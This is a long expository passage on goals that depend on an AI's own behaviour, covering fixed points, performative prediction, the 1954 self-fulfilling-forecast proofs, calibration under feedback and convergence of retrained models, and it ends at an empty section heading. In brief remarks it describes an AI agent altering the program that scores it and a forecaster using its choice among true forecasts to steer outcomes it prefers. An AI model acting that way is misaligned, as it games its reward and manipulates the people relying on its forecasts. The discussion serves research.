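# Goals that refer to the AI's own behaviour and the fixed-point problems they create

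## How a goal can depend on the behaviour it produces

A goal refers to an AI system's own behaviour when the standard for success depends partly on what the system does. An AI has such a goal if it must forecast an event accurately and people change the event by acting on the forecast. So does an AI that must earn reward from a program it can edit, or one that must do what a person wants while its conduct shapes what that person wants. In each case, the AI's behaviour changes the target, and the new target calls for different behaviour. Mathematicians call an outcome a fixed point when the behaviour matches the target it produces. Much of the work on such goals concerns which fixed points exist, which one a system reaches, and whether that one is desirable.

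Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example in which an AI has to state the probability of an event that its answer will influence. A founder asks the AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. How much they invest and how hard everyone then works depend on the number they see, so a higher estimate makes success more likely.

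People can already put this question to a language model. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the anonymised profiles of 9,000 founders and had them pick out the successful ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 29% of the founders it picked, in a sample where 9% had succeeded. That is 3.2 times the base rate, while the leading venture capital firms reach 2.9 times theirs. A company counted as a success if it sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million, so raising money from investors can itself count as the success that the models forecast. The benchmark has no feedback loop, though, because the outcomes were already on record when the models answered and no investor could act on the answers.

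### The reaction map and its fixed points

Suppose that if the AI announces a probability p, the company then succeeds with probability g(p). The function g is the reaction map. More generally, a reaction map takes what a system announces or does and returns what then happens, or what the target becomes. A fixed point is a value p with g(p) = p. In the founder's case, it is an announcement that is true once the AI has made it.

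Heitzig gives the startup this reaction map:

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

With the first term alone, every announcement would come true. The product after it is the gap between announcement and outcome, which is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, where the graph of g crosses the diagonal. The last bracket is zero only at −1/3, which is not a probability, so it adds no crossing. The bracket also keeps the curve rising throughout, from g(0) = 0.05 to g(1) = 0.95. Heitzig built the curve to have these crossings and did not estimate it from real companies, so it illustrates what such a loop can do but is not evidence of how investors behave.

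The three fixed points differ in whether nearby announcements move towards them or away from them. Suppose the AI announces a number, learns what chance of success resulted, announces that instead, and repeats. From 0.7, the announcements run 0.674, 0.640, 0.594 and continue down towards 0.1, because each one is a little too high and each correction discourages the investors further. From 0.85, they run 0.855, 0.859, 0.864 and rise slowly towards 0.9. An AI that began at exactly 0.8 would stay there, but from 0.79 it would fall to 0.1, and from 0.81 it would climb to 0.9.

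The slope of g explains the difference. Close to a fixed point, each round of correction multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope at that point:

- At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so the error halves each round.
- At 0.9 it is about 0.79, so the error shrinks by only a fifth, hence the slow climb.
- At 0.8 it is about 1.17, and the error grows by a sixth.

A fixed point is attracting if repeated adjustment returns to it after a small push. Here 0.1 and 0.9 are attracting and 0.8 is repelling. The point 0.8 separates two basins, the ranges of starting values from which adjustment leads to 0.1 or to 0.9. The slope can also be negative, when a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Successive forecasts then alternate between the two sides of the fixed point, and they converge on it only if the slope is above −1.

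### Existence, number, reach and merit

Four questions about a loop are easy to confuse: whether a fixed point exists, whether there is only one, whether a given process will reach it, and whether it is any good. We can infer little about the others from a yes to one of them.

A fixed point may not exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes a reaction map that returns p + 0.01 for any announced probability p up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 for any p above it. No announcement comes true. For example, announcing 0.5 produces 0.51, and announcing 0.51 produces 0.5. This happens because the map drops suddenly just above 0.5, and such drops have ordinary causes. Perdomo mentions that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below some fixed threshold, so the help students get drops abruptly at that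 threshold.

The startup case has three fixed points, and announcing any of them would be truthful, so an instruction to be truthful does not determine which one the AI should announce. Heitzig worries that any rule for choosing among them gives the system discretion over the founder's future, which a capable system could in principle use to favour outcomes it likes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a design for an AI that only predicts, in which a component outside the predictor chooses among multiple fixed points by explicit, audited criteria. If there are no fixed points, that component can choose a forecast that comes close to matching the outcome it produces. This second rule would not single out a forecast on Perdomo's map, because every possible forecast there misses by exactly 0.01.

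Whether a process reaches a fixed point depends on the process as well as the map. The self-defeating map g(p) = 1 − p has one fixed point, 0.5, but an AI that starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting itself will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. An AI that solved the equation first would announce 0.5 and be right immediately. In the startup example, Heitzig sets the founder's chances at 0.4 if the AI declines to answer. If the AI announced 0.4 first, the chance would fall to about 0.31, and further corrections would bring it down to 0.1, so the AI would never find the fixed point at 0.9.

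Fixed points can also differ in how good they are, in at least two senses. The founder would much rather hear 0.9 than 0.1, though either forecast would be true once announced. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. At a fixed point p, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 at 0.8. A forecaster that aimed only to minimise this error would have a reason to avoid 0.8 but no reason to prefer the company's success to its failure.

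Truth and accuracy differ even more on Perdomo's map. A forecaster that picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will match the frequency of the event on average, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible on that map. Announcing 0 is slightly false, because the event then has a 1% chance, but its expected squared error is only 0.01.

### Three theorems

Mathematicians have general results on the first three questions, and each result asks for something different from the reaction map.

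Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a fixed point. A map is continuous if a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output, and a region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the theorem for a single probability with a pencil line drawn from any point on the left edge of a square to any point on the right edge. If the pencil never leaves the square or lifts off the page, the line must touch the diagonal somewhere. The economists and social scientists who argued in the 1950s that a public prediction can still come true relied on this theorem. It establishes that a fixed point exists, but not how many there are or how to reach one. It does not apply to Perdomo's map, whose graph jumps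 over the diagonal.

Banach's theorem places a stricter condition on the map, which must be a contraction. This means that for some constant c below 1, any two inputs lead to outputs at most c times as far apart as the inputs were. The space must also have no missing points, so that any sequence of guesses that bunch ever closer together converges to a point in the space. The numbers from 0 to 1, including the endpoints, meet this second condition. When both conditions hold, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated adjustment converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the error by at most c.

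The startup map as a whole is not a contraction, because the announcements 0.8 and 0.9 are 0.1 apart and so are their outcomes. But if the AI may announce only values between 0 and 0.2, the outcomes stay between 0.05 and about 0.153, and the slope of g never exceeds 0.6. Banach's theorem then applies, and every starting point in that range leads to 0.1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the theorem to models that developers retrain repeatedly, where it gives a single resting point if the data change little enough in response to each new model.

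By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an order-preserving map on a complete lattice has a least fixed point and a greatest one, even if the map is not continuous. A map is order-preserving if raising the input never lowers the output. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Examples are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the collection of all subsets of a given set, with a smaller set ranking below any set that contains it. For the startup, the least and greatest fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved a version for subsets in 1927, and Tarski (1955) published the general theorem in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*.

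Jumps in the map don't rule out a fixed point here, provided they go upwards. Suppose investors fund the company only if the forecast is at least 0.5, and their money raises its chances from 0.2 to 0.7. The map is discontinuous at 0.5, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, but 0.2 and 0.7 are both fixed points. The guarantee for upward jumps doesn't cover forecasts that work against themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that when a traffic service predicts a quiet road, drivers switch to it and fill it, so predicting less traffic leads to more.

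Heitzig applies the theorem to sets of probabilities instead of single ones, so that the AI reports the least fixed point and has nothing left to choose. "Least" and "greatest" do not mean "worst" and "best" here. If p were the chance of bankruptcy, the greatest fixed point would be the worst one for the founder.

### Where the loop can run

The startup's p is a single number, and its reaction map g can be written in one line. In other loops, p may be a whole model or a pattern of conduct, and the designer may have no formula for g and may be able to learn it only by trying things out. Loops also differ in how the behaviour affects the target.

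- The loop can run through the event that a system forecasts, as it does for the founder.
- It can run through the training data, as when a video platform displays what its model expects people to like, viewers click on what they see, and the next version of the model learns from those clicks.
- It can run through the reward function, the program that scores an AI agent's behaviour, if the agent is able to alter that program or what goes into it.
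- It can run through human judgement, when an AI's conduct changes what people want from it; *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contains the hypothetical case of a government that responds to an unreliable AI border monitor by sending in the army.
- And it can run through the definition of the goal, if designers tell a system to do whatever a person would endorse after long reflection and the system's own actions affect how that reflection goes.

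## Whether a forecast that changes its outcome can still come true

Economists were arguing about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern published a book-length attack on economic forecasting, partly because he thought economies too complex to follow the regular patterns that forecasters claimed to see. He also argued that even if the patterns were real, once enough people accepted a forecast, they would react to it and make it fail. As Friedman recounts in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes trying to outguess Professor Moriarty, an equally clever opponent trying to outguess him. Each guess prompts a counter-guess, and the chain never ends. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy, because far more than two people are guessing.

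In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, the depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The bank was fictitious, and Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek story in which an oracle's prophecy helps to cause the events it foretells. Popper's term also covers predictions that defeat themselves.

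In terms of the reaction map g, Morgenstern's claim is that g(p) never equals p for a forecast that people take seriously. Merton's bank is a counterexample, because the forecast of failure comes true. This example leaves open whether a forecaster who wants to make accurate public forecasts can generally do so.

### The proofs of 1954

Two papers published in 1954 concluded that such a forecast can come true, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody affected by it hears, from a public one. In their model of a market, suppliers base their decisions partly on an announced price P, and the actual price is then R(P), where R is the reaction map. If R is continuous and prices stay within fixed limits, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a price P* with R(P*) = P*, so a public forecast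 of P* will be correct.

Simon considered an election. Suppose that 52% of voters would choose candidate A if nobody published a poll. A pollster who knows this can correctly forecast 52% in private, but publishing the forecast may make it wrong. Some voters may switch to the candidate they see winning (a bandwagon effect) or to the one they see losing (an underdog effect). For illustration, suppose each point by which the forecast puts A above 50% moves half a point of the vote.

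- With a bandwagon effect, publishing 52% produces 53%, so the forecast is too low. The pollster should publish 54%. That is four points above 50%, which brings A two more points, and 52 + 2 = 54.
- With an underdog effect, publishing 52% produces 51%, so the forecast is too high. The pollster should publish 51⅓%, which costs A two thirds of a point and leaves exactly 51⅓%.

Some forecast will be correct as long as voters' response to it is continuous, even if the response is not linear. Simon could show this with Brouwer's theorem because vote shares stay between 0% and 100%. The graph of the response must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting vote share.

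The correct forecast in Simon's argument can still do harm. Suppose A would get 52% of the vote without a poll, and each point by which the forecast differs from 50% moves two points of the vote towards the predicted leader. A forecast of 48% for A would also be correct, because it is two points below 50%, so A would lose four points and finish with 48%. The pollster would have correctly predicted A's defeat in an election that A would have won without the poll.

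The proof also does not give the forecaster a way to find the correct price, which could exist without anyone ever learning what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the announcement. In elections, even the direction of the response may be unclear. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a single published probability can produce a bandwagon effect, complacency among the leader's supporters and extra effort by opponents, and that researchers often cannot separate these effects. If a market gives candidate A an 85% chance and B wins, the estimate may have been wrong, or publishing it may have changed what voters did.

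In Palacio-Vera's own model, a correct public forecast sometimes requires less knowledge. The model includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after a mistake. When hermits make up a significant share of the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one isn't, mainly because of the forecaster's credibility.

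In 1961, John Muth built on the 1954 proofs to develop the theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations agree with the predictions of the economist's model. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes the irony that Modigliani and Simon both disliked that theory.

### Responses that jump

Critics have attacked the proofs for their dependence on continuity. The cosmologist Barrow objected in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete choices, such as a vote for one candidate or the other. He is right mathematically, but the objection matters less in a large electorate. If a small change in the forecast never changes more than one vote in a million, some forecast will be right to within about a millionth of the vote.

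The serious problem arises when many people change their behaviour at the same threshold, such as 50% in an election. Suppose that 51% of voters support A, and that 3% of voters will switch away from whichever candidate is forecast to win. If the pollster forecasts a win for A, A gets 48%. If the pollster forecasts a loss, A gets 54%, and if the pollster forecasts a tie, A gets 51%, so any forecast the pollster publishes will be wrong.

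A starker case is an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%. For example, a government might ship in grain whenever the official forecast puts the chance of famine at 50% or more. If the grain always prevents the famine, and famine is certain without it, then a forecast of 10% or 49% leads to famine, while a forecast of 50% or 90% prevents it. Every forecast therefore differs from the true probability by at least 50 percentage points.

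If g(p) = 1 − p, full corrections from 0.2 swing between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever, but moving only halfway from 0.2 towards 0.8 gives 0.5, which is correct. Halfway corrections don't solve the famine case, because no forecast there matches the probability it produces. Starting from 0.2, the forecasts run 0.6, 0.3, 0.65, 0.325 and settle into a swing between one third and two thirds.

The literature has not settled how common such jumps are. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Henshel (1995) for the view that the 1954 theorem hardly ever applies, because real social behaviour is so unlike the continuous responses it assumes. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

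Recent work in machine learning often still assumes continuity. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in a study that includes German job centres, where people predicted to be unemployed for a long time can get a training place that shortens their unemployment. The assumption is easier to defend for a whole population than for one person. A jobseeker's prospects may jump at the cutoff for training, but if people are at different distances from the cutoff, a small change to the model moves only a few of them across it.

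### Choosing the forecast at random

Perdomo, whose paper takes its title from Grunberg and Modigliani's, drops the continuity assumption by letting the forecaster choose at random among several numbers. Each person has features x, such as age and smoking history. The forecaster f draws a forecast p from a probability distribution that depends on x, and people hear the number drawn. The outcome y, say 1 for heart disease and 0 for none, may depend on x and p in any way, but the forecast cannot change x. The forecaster does not know how people will respond and can learn this only by issuing forecasts and recording what happens.

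Perdomo then defines what it means for the forecasts to be right. Take a collection C of tests, where each test c assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of features and forecast. The forecaster is performatively multicalibrated, to within ε, if every test in C satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε.

Here y − p is the error, and E is the average over people, forecasts and the outcomes those forecasts produce. If C contains only the test that gives everyone weight 1, the forecasts need to match the outcomes only on average over the whole population. A test that gives weight 1 to smokers and 0 to everyone else requires them to match on average among smokers. Other tests set the weight according to the forecast, so that errors at high forecasts cannot cancel opposite errors at low ones. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the definition is equivalent to saying that no test in C can distinguish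 the real outcomes from ones simulated by tossing a coin with bias p for each person.

Perdomo finds such a forecaster by reducing the problem to online calibration, which looks harder. In online calibration, a forecaster faces an opponent over many rounds, and the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Statisticians have known since the 1990s that the forecaster can stay calibrated over the whole sequence even if the opponent tries to prevent it. A population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to forecast than such an opponent, so the same algorithms work on it.

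One of them, called K29, chooses each forecast so that past errors cancel. For each p it could announce, it adds up its previous errors, weighting errors more heavily if they involved people similar to the present one or forecasts close to p. If the total at p = 1 is zero or more, the algorithm has been forecasting too low in similar cases and announces 1. If the total at p = 0 is zero or less, it announces 0. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere between, and the algorithm announces that value. This is much the same argument as Simon's, in which a continuous curve has to cross a line, but here the curve comes from the algorithm's weighting scheme, which the designer can make continuous whatever people do.

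After n rounds, Perdomo keeps all n of the forecasting rules that the algorithm used along the way. For each new person, the final forecaster picks one of those rules at random and applies it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on every test is at most

R(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where R(n) is the most that the errors, weighted by any one test, can add up to in the online game, and |C| is the number of tests. For good algorithms R(n) grows like √n, so the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data. A forecaster that had no influence at all could not improve on that rate in general. With 100 tests that are continuous in p, and 95% confidence, the bound for K29 comes to about 0.21 after 10,000 observations and 0.021 after a million. The 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast exists, and Perdomo supplies a practical method for producing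 one.

### What "correct" now means

The famine example shows how randomising helps. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each year to decide whether to announce a 49.9% or a 50% chance of famine. Grain arrives and prevents famine only if the forecast is 50%. Over many years, famine therefore strikes about half the time, which almost exactly matches the average forecast.

Each individual forecast is still badly wrong, since famine is certain after an announcement of 49.9% and impossible after an announcement of 50%. The forecasts pass because the tests that K29 handles must be continuous in p. Such a test gives nearly the same weight to both forecasts, so the error at 49.9%, which is about one half too low, cancels the error at 50%, which is one half too high. A test that gave weight 1 to forecasts below 50% and −1 to the rest would reveal the problem immediately. Randomising could not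 help the forecasts pass it, because on this map the weighted errors all have the same sign and cannot cancel. The government could easily run this test, since 50% is the threshold it acts on. An official who kept separate records for the two forecasts would soon learn that famine never follows an announcement of 50%.

What counts as a correct forecast has changed since 1954. Simon's pollster published one number, and it came true. Perdomo's forecaster is right on average across the forecasts it issues, including within any group the tests examine, but it may never issue a number that is true of the individual case. That may be good enough for an insurer setting premiums across thousands of people, but it is much less useful to one person who has to act on the number.

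### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo's second result is that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still be about as inaccurate as the situation allows. The proof uses Perdomo's map with no fixed point, where the outcome lies one percentage point above a forecast of 0.5 and one point below a forecast just over it. The forecaster chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and 0.5 + α, for some very small α. On a test c, its error is

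(0.01/2) × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)).

For any continuous test, this approaches zero as α does. The event is close to a coin toss, and the variance of its outcomes is about as large as the forecaster's expected squared error, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. The forecasts themselves keep the event hard to predict, but someone looking only at the records would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the difficulty lay in the event itself.

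Always announcing 0, or always announcing 1, reduces the expected squared error to 0.01. Neither announcement explains any variation either, since the forecaster says the same thing every time. They do better because they make the outcome nearly certain, which leaves little variation to explain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. These are the most accurate forecasts on this map, but each is off by one percentage point every time, so they fail the simplest calibration test if the tolerance is smaller than that, while the least accurate forecasts pass.

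Asking for accuracy instead of calibration does not determine which forecast to make, because forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well. If the event is a heart attack, forecasting 0 leaves almost everybody healthy and forecasting 1 leaves almost everybody ill. Perdomo suggests that developers reconsider what prediction is for and build the answer into the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. That formula can include the outcome as well as the error.

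The famine example is a stronger reason to do so. The forecaster that tosses a coin is calibrated against continuous tests and has an expected squared error of about 0.25, but people starve in about half the years. A forecaster that announces 50% every year has a squared error of exactly 0.25 and is wrong every time, because the famine never comes.

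## Models retrained on the outcomes they cause

Most developers whose models affect people retrain them on new data, rather than solving for a fixed point or picking forecasts at random. A bank, for example, fits a model to its records of who repaid, uses the model to set interest rates, and later fits a new model to newer records. If the first model predicts a high risk of default for an applicant, the bank charges that person more, and the larger payments make default more likely. The first model therefore influences the records that the bank uses to fit the second.

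Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this practice mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They treated retraining as repeated adjustment towards a fixed point, and studied when this process converges and how good the final model is. Developers had generally seen retraining as a chore, needed because the world keeps drifting away from the data.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the developer deploys the model, people's features and outcomes follow some distribution D(θ), and the function D is called the distribution map. It depends only on the model now in use, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

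PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

In the idealised form of retraining, repeated risk minimisation, the developer collects data under the current model θₜ and then finds the model that fits those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₜ).

The reaction map here takes a deployed model and returns the model that best fits the resulting data. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of that map, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A developer can test for stability by judging every candidate on the data that the deployed model produced, but to test for optimality they would have to judge each candidate on the data that it would itself produce.

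Suppose an event has probability 0.3 + 0.5p when the model announces p, and the loss is the squared error. If the model starts by announcing 0, retraining gives 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and the announcements approach 0.6. At 0.6 the event happens 60% of the time, so the model is stable, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For any p, the performative risk is 0.30 − 0.10p, because the p² terms cancel. This is lowest at p = 1, so the optimal model always announces 1. The event then has probability 0.8, and the expected squared error is 0.20.

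The stable model predicts the probability accurately, while the optimal model overstates it by 20 percentage points. The optimal model achieves a lower error through steering, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure as the part of the change in loss that comes from moving the data. Changing the prediction from 0.6 to 1 would raise the error on the present data from 0.24 to 0.40, but announcing the new prediction also makes the event more common, which lowers the error to 0.20. If the event is a loan default, the optimal model raises the default rate from 60% to 80%, and the bank gains only a more predictable set of borrowers.

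Stable models can also do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the record matches the forecast. Retraining on such records would not show that some of the patients could have lived. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a developer collects after deploying one never count against it.

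### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if εβ/γ is less than 1. The three constants describe the loss and the population:

- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. It is a minimum curvature: as the parameters move away from their best values, the loss must rise at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ.
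- β is the smoothness of the loss. Each data point pulls the parameters in some direction with some force, given by the gradient of the loss, and β limits how much that pull can change when the data point changes by one unit.
- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. The distance between datasets is the "earth mover's" distance, the average distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

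The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the average gradient of the loss at any given parameters differs by at most βεd. At the best fit to the second model's data, the average gradient on those data is zero, so on the first model's data it is at most βεd. By strong convexity, the average gradient at a distance r from the best fit is at least γr, so the two best fits are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's theorem guarantees a unique fixed point.

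In the example, the squared error has γ = 2 and β = 2, and ε is 0.5, the slope of 0.3 + 0.5p, so the ratio is 0.5. The forecast's distance from the fixed point of 0.6 does halve each round, from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075, and is below 0.001 after ten rounds. With the same starting distance and a ratio of 0.95, guaranteeing that accuracy would take 125 rounds, or 125 years for a bank that has to wait a year for each new set of defaults.

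A second theorem limits the distance between a stable model and an optimal one to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that retraining also approximately minimises performative risk, which is a fair description when ε is small. In the example, L is 1 and the limit is 0.5, half the range of possible forecasts. The actual gap is 0.4.

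The gap can be large even when retraining converges. Suppose that announcing a forecast p gives the event a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p. Retraining from 0 gives forecasts of 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and eventually 0.5. Each of these rounds increases the expected squared error, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 0.5. Announcing 0 or 1 would give an error of only 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues noted that performative risk can be concave, with its lowest values at the edges, even if the loss and the population meet every condition of the convergence theorem.

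### When a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues constructed counterexamples to show that each of the theorem's conditions is necessary. In one, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the data point y always equals εθ, and the loss is yθ multiplied by a constant. This loss is linear in θ, so it is not strongly convex, and the best fit is at one end of the range unless y is 0. The only stable value of θ is 0, and retraining from any other value jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. In ordinary machine learning, the lack of strong convexity mostly just slows training.

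Too strong a reaction also prevents convergence. The self-defeating map g(p) = 1 − p has a ratio of exactly 1 under squared error, and retraining alternates between two forecasts. If the reaction jumps, ε is infinite and there may be no stable model. In the famine example, the announced forecasts under retraining would be 0, then 1, then 0, and they would be completely wrong every year.

A stable model exists under much weaker conditions than convergence requires. If the possible parameters form a closed and bounded set and the loss is convex and continuous, there is at least one stable model for any finite ε. Retraining can also converge when the ratio is above 1. The startup's reaction map is too steep at 0.8 to meet the condition, yet retraining still settles from almost any starting forecast, though the founder has no guarantee that it will always settle at the same point.

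### Simulated borrowers

To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants try to look creditworthy. They took 18,357 records from a public dataset of borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could alter three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. The bank predicted default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. After each new model, every applicant lowered their predicted risk by shifting each of the three features by ε times the model's weight on it. A larger ε meant that features were easier to change.

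Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the models settled close to the optimal model when ε was small and swung back and forth when it was large. Only the setting ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, but retraining also converged at other small values. The researchers also tried a procedure that needs less computation because it takes only one small training step per deployment. It converged at small values of ε, although none of the settings met its stricter condition.

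The borrowers' records are real, but the researchers chose the formula for how borrowers react. The simulation also fixes in advance whether each person defaults, so it represents applicants who disguise their risk but not those whom a high interest rate pushes into default. Later experiments have much the same weakness. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no dataset that records a real-world distribution map. To collect one, a researcher would have to deploy many models on real people and wait for each population to respond, which could be slow, expensive or unethical. The convergence theorems therefore have much stronger support than any claim about which real systems meet their conditions.

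### Neural networks and older data

The 2020 theorem is hard to apply to neural networks because their loss is rarely convex in the parameters. It also assumes that people react to the model's parameters, but applicants usually see only a decision or a score. Mofakhami and colleagues addressed both problems in 2023 by letting the data depend on the model's predictions and requiring the loss to be strongly convex only in those predictions. Squared error meets this requirement whatever network produces the forecast. For losses that are not convex at all, Li and Wai proved a weaker result, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe as "good enough" stability. Training reaches a model whose average gradient on the data it induces is small, though another model may fit those data better.

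Real populations also take time to respond. Applicants may need several rounds to change their finances, so Brown and colleagues let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. Retraining then has to reach a model and a population that no longer change each other, and it does so under a similar limit on sensitivity.

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed that the original convergence guarantee is the best possible for retraining on the latest data alone. On some problems that meet the assumptions, the error after each round is at least εβ/γ times the error before it. They also studied training on a mixture of the latest data and data from earlier deployments. In a version of the prediction-based theory, the corresponding ratio normally has to stay below 1, but averaging the last two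 datasets guarantees convergence for ratios up to about 1.155, given a slightly stronger assumption about how people react.

Older data can help when forecasts overshoot, as they do with g(p) = 1 − p. Retraining on only the latest data makes the forecasts alternate between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging the last two datasets gives 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.55, 0.525, which approaches 0.5 because outcomes that were too high offset outcomes that were too low. With g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the forecasts don't overshoot, so older data only slow them down. The third forecast after 0 is about 0.47, compared with 0.525 under ordinary retraining. Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that, in the 2020 setting, there are problems on which no mixture of old and new data can reduce the error to less than εβ/(2γ) of its previous value each round, half the original ratio.

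They also tested the idea on credit records, this time with rejected applicants who redrew their changeable features from the general population. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the population reacted to it. Averaging two datasets instead of one nearly halved that change in the early rounds. Averaging more datasets reduced it further, but by less each time, and the time and memory required grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

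### Several learners at once

A bank's applicants also respond to what other banks do. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to competing learners, such as universities that select from overlapping pools of students or navigation apps whose forecasts jointly determine the traffic. Each learner retrains on its own data, but those data depend on everyone's models. If learner i has the ratio rᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γ, where εᵢ measures how strongly its data react to a change in the models taken together, retraining converges to a unique stable combination when

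√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1.

With equal ratios of 0.5, the condition holds for three learners, where the root is about 0.87, but fails for four, where it is exactly 1. Each learner might still have converged on its own. Piliouras and Yu studied learners that share a single population and found that retraining can also become chaotic, so the models never settle.

In a stable combination, each learner's model is the best fit to its present data, but a learner might still lower its loss by choosing a model that shifts the data in its favour. A Nash equilibrium rules this out, because no learner could lower its loss by changing its model, even counting the effect on the data. Narang and colleagues could find Nash equilibria efficiently only under much more restrictive conditions than they needed for stable combinations.

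### How precisely a developer can know the stable model

The theorems mostly assume that the developer sees the whole distribution, but a real developer sees only a sample. A sampling error in one round's estimate changes the model, which changes the next round's data. Suppose the developer in the 0.3 + 0.5p example observes 1,000 people per round. Near 0.6, a single sample would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.0 percentage points. Because half of each round's error passes into the next, the margin settles at about 3.5 points.

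*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives this accumulated error for one learner or many. In large samples, the estimates follow a normal distribution around the models that retraining would produce with unlimited data, and the variance includes a contribution from every earlier round. Developers can therefore put confidence intervals on a retrained model. Under the paper's conditions, no other well-behaved estimation method has a smaller variance in large samples.

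Zhang and colleagues also provide intervals for the optimal model, but the developer first has to fit a model of how people react and then calculate which predictor would do best if that model were true. The interval surrounds the result. If the assumed form of the reaction is badly wrong, collecting more data will make the interval narrower without bringing it closer to the true optimum.

### Learners in an economy

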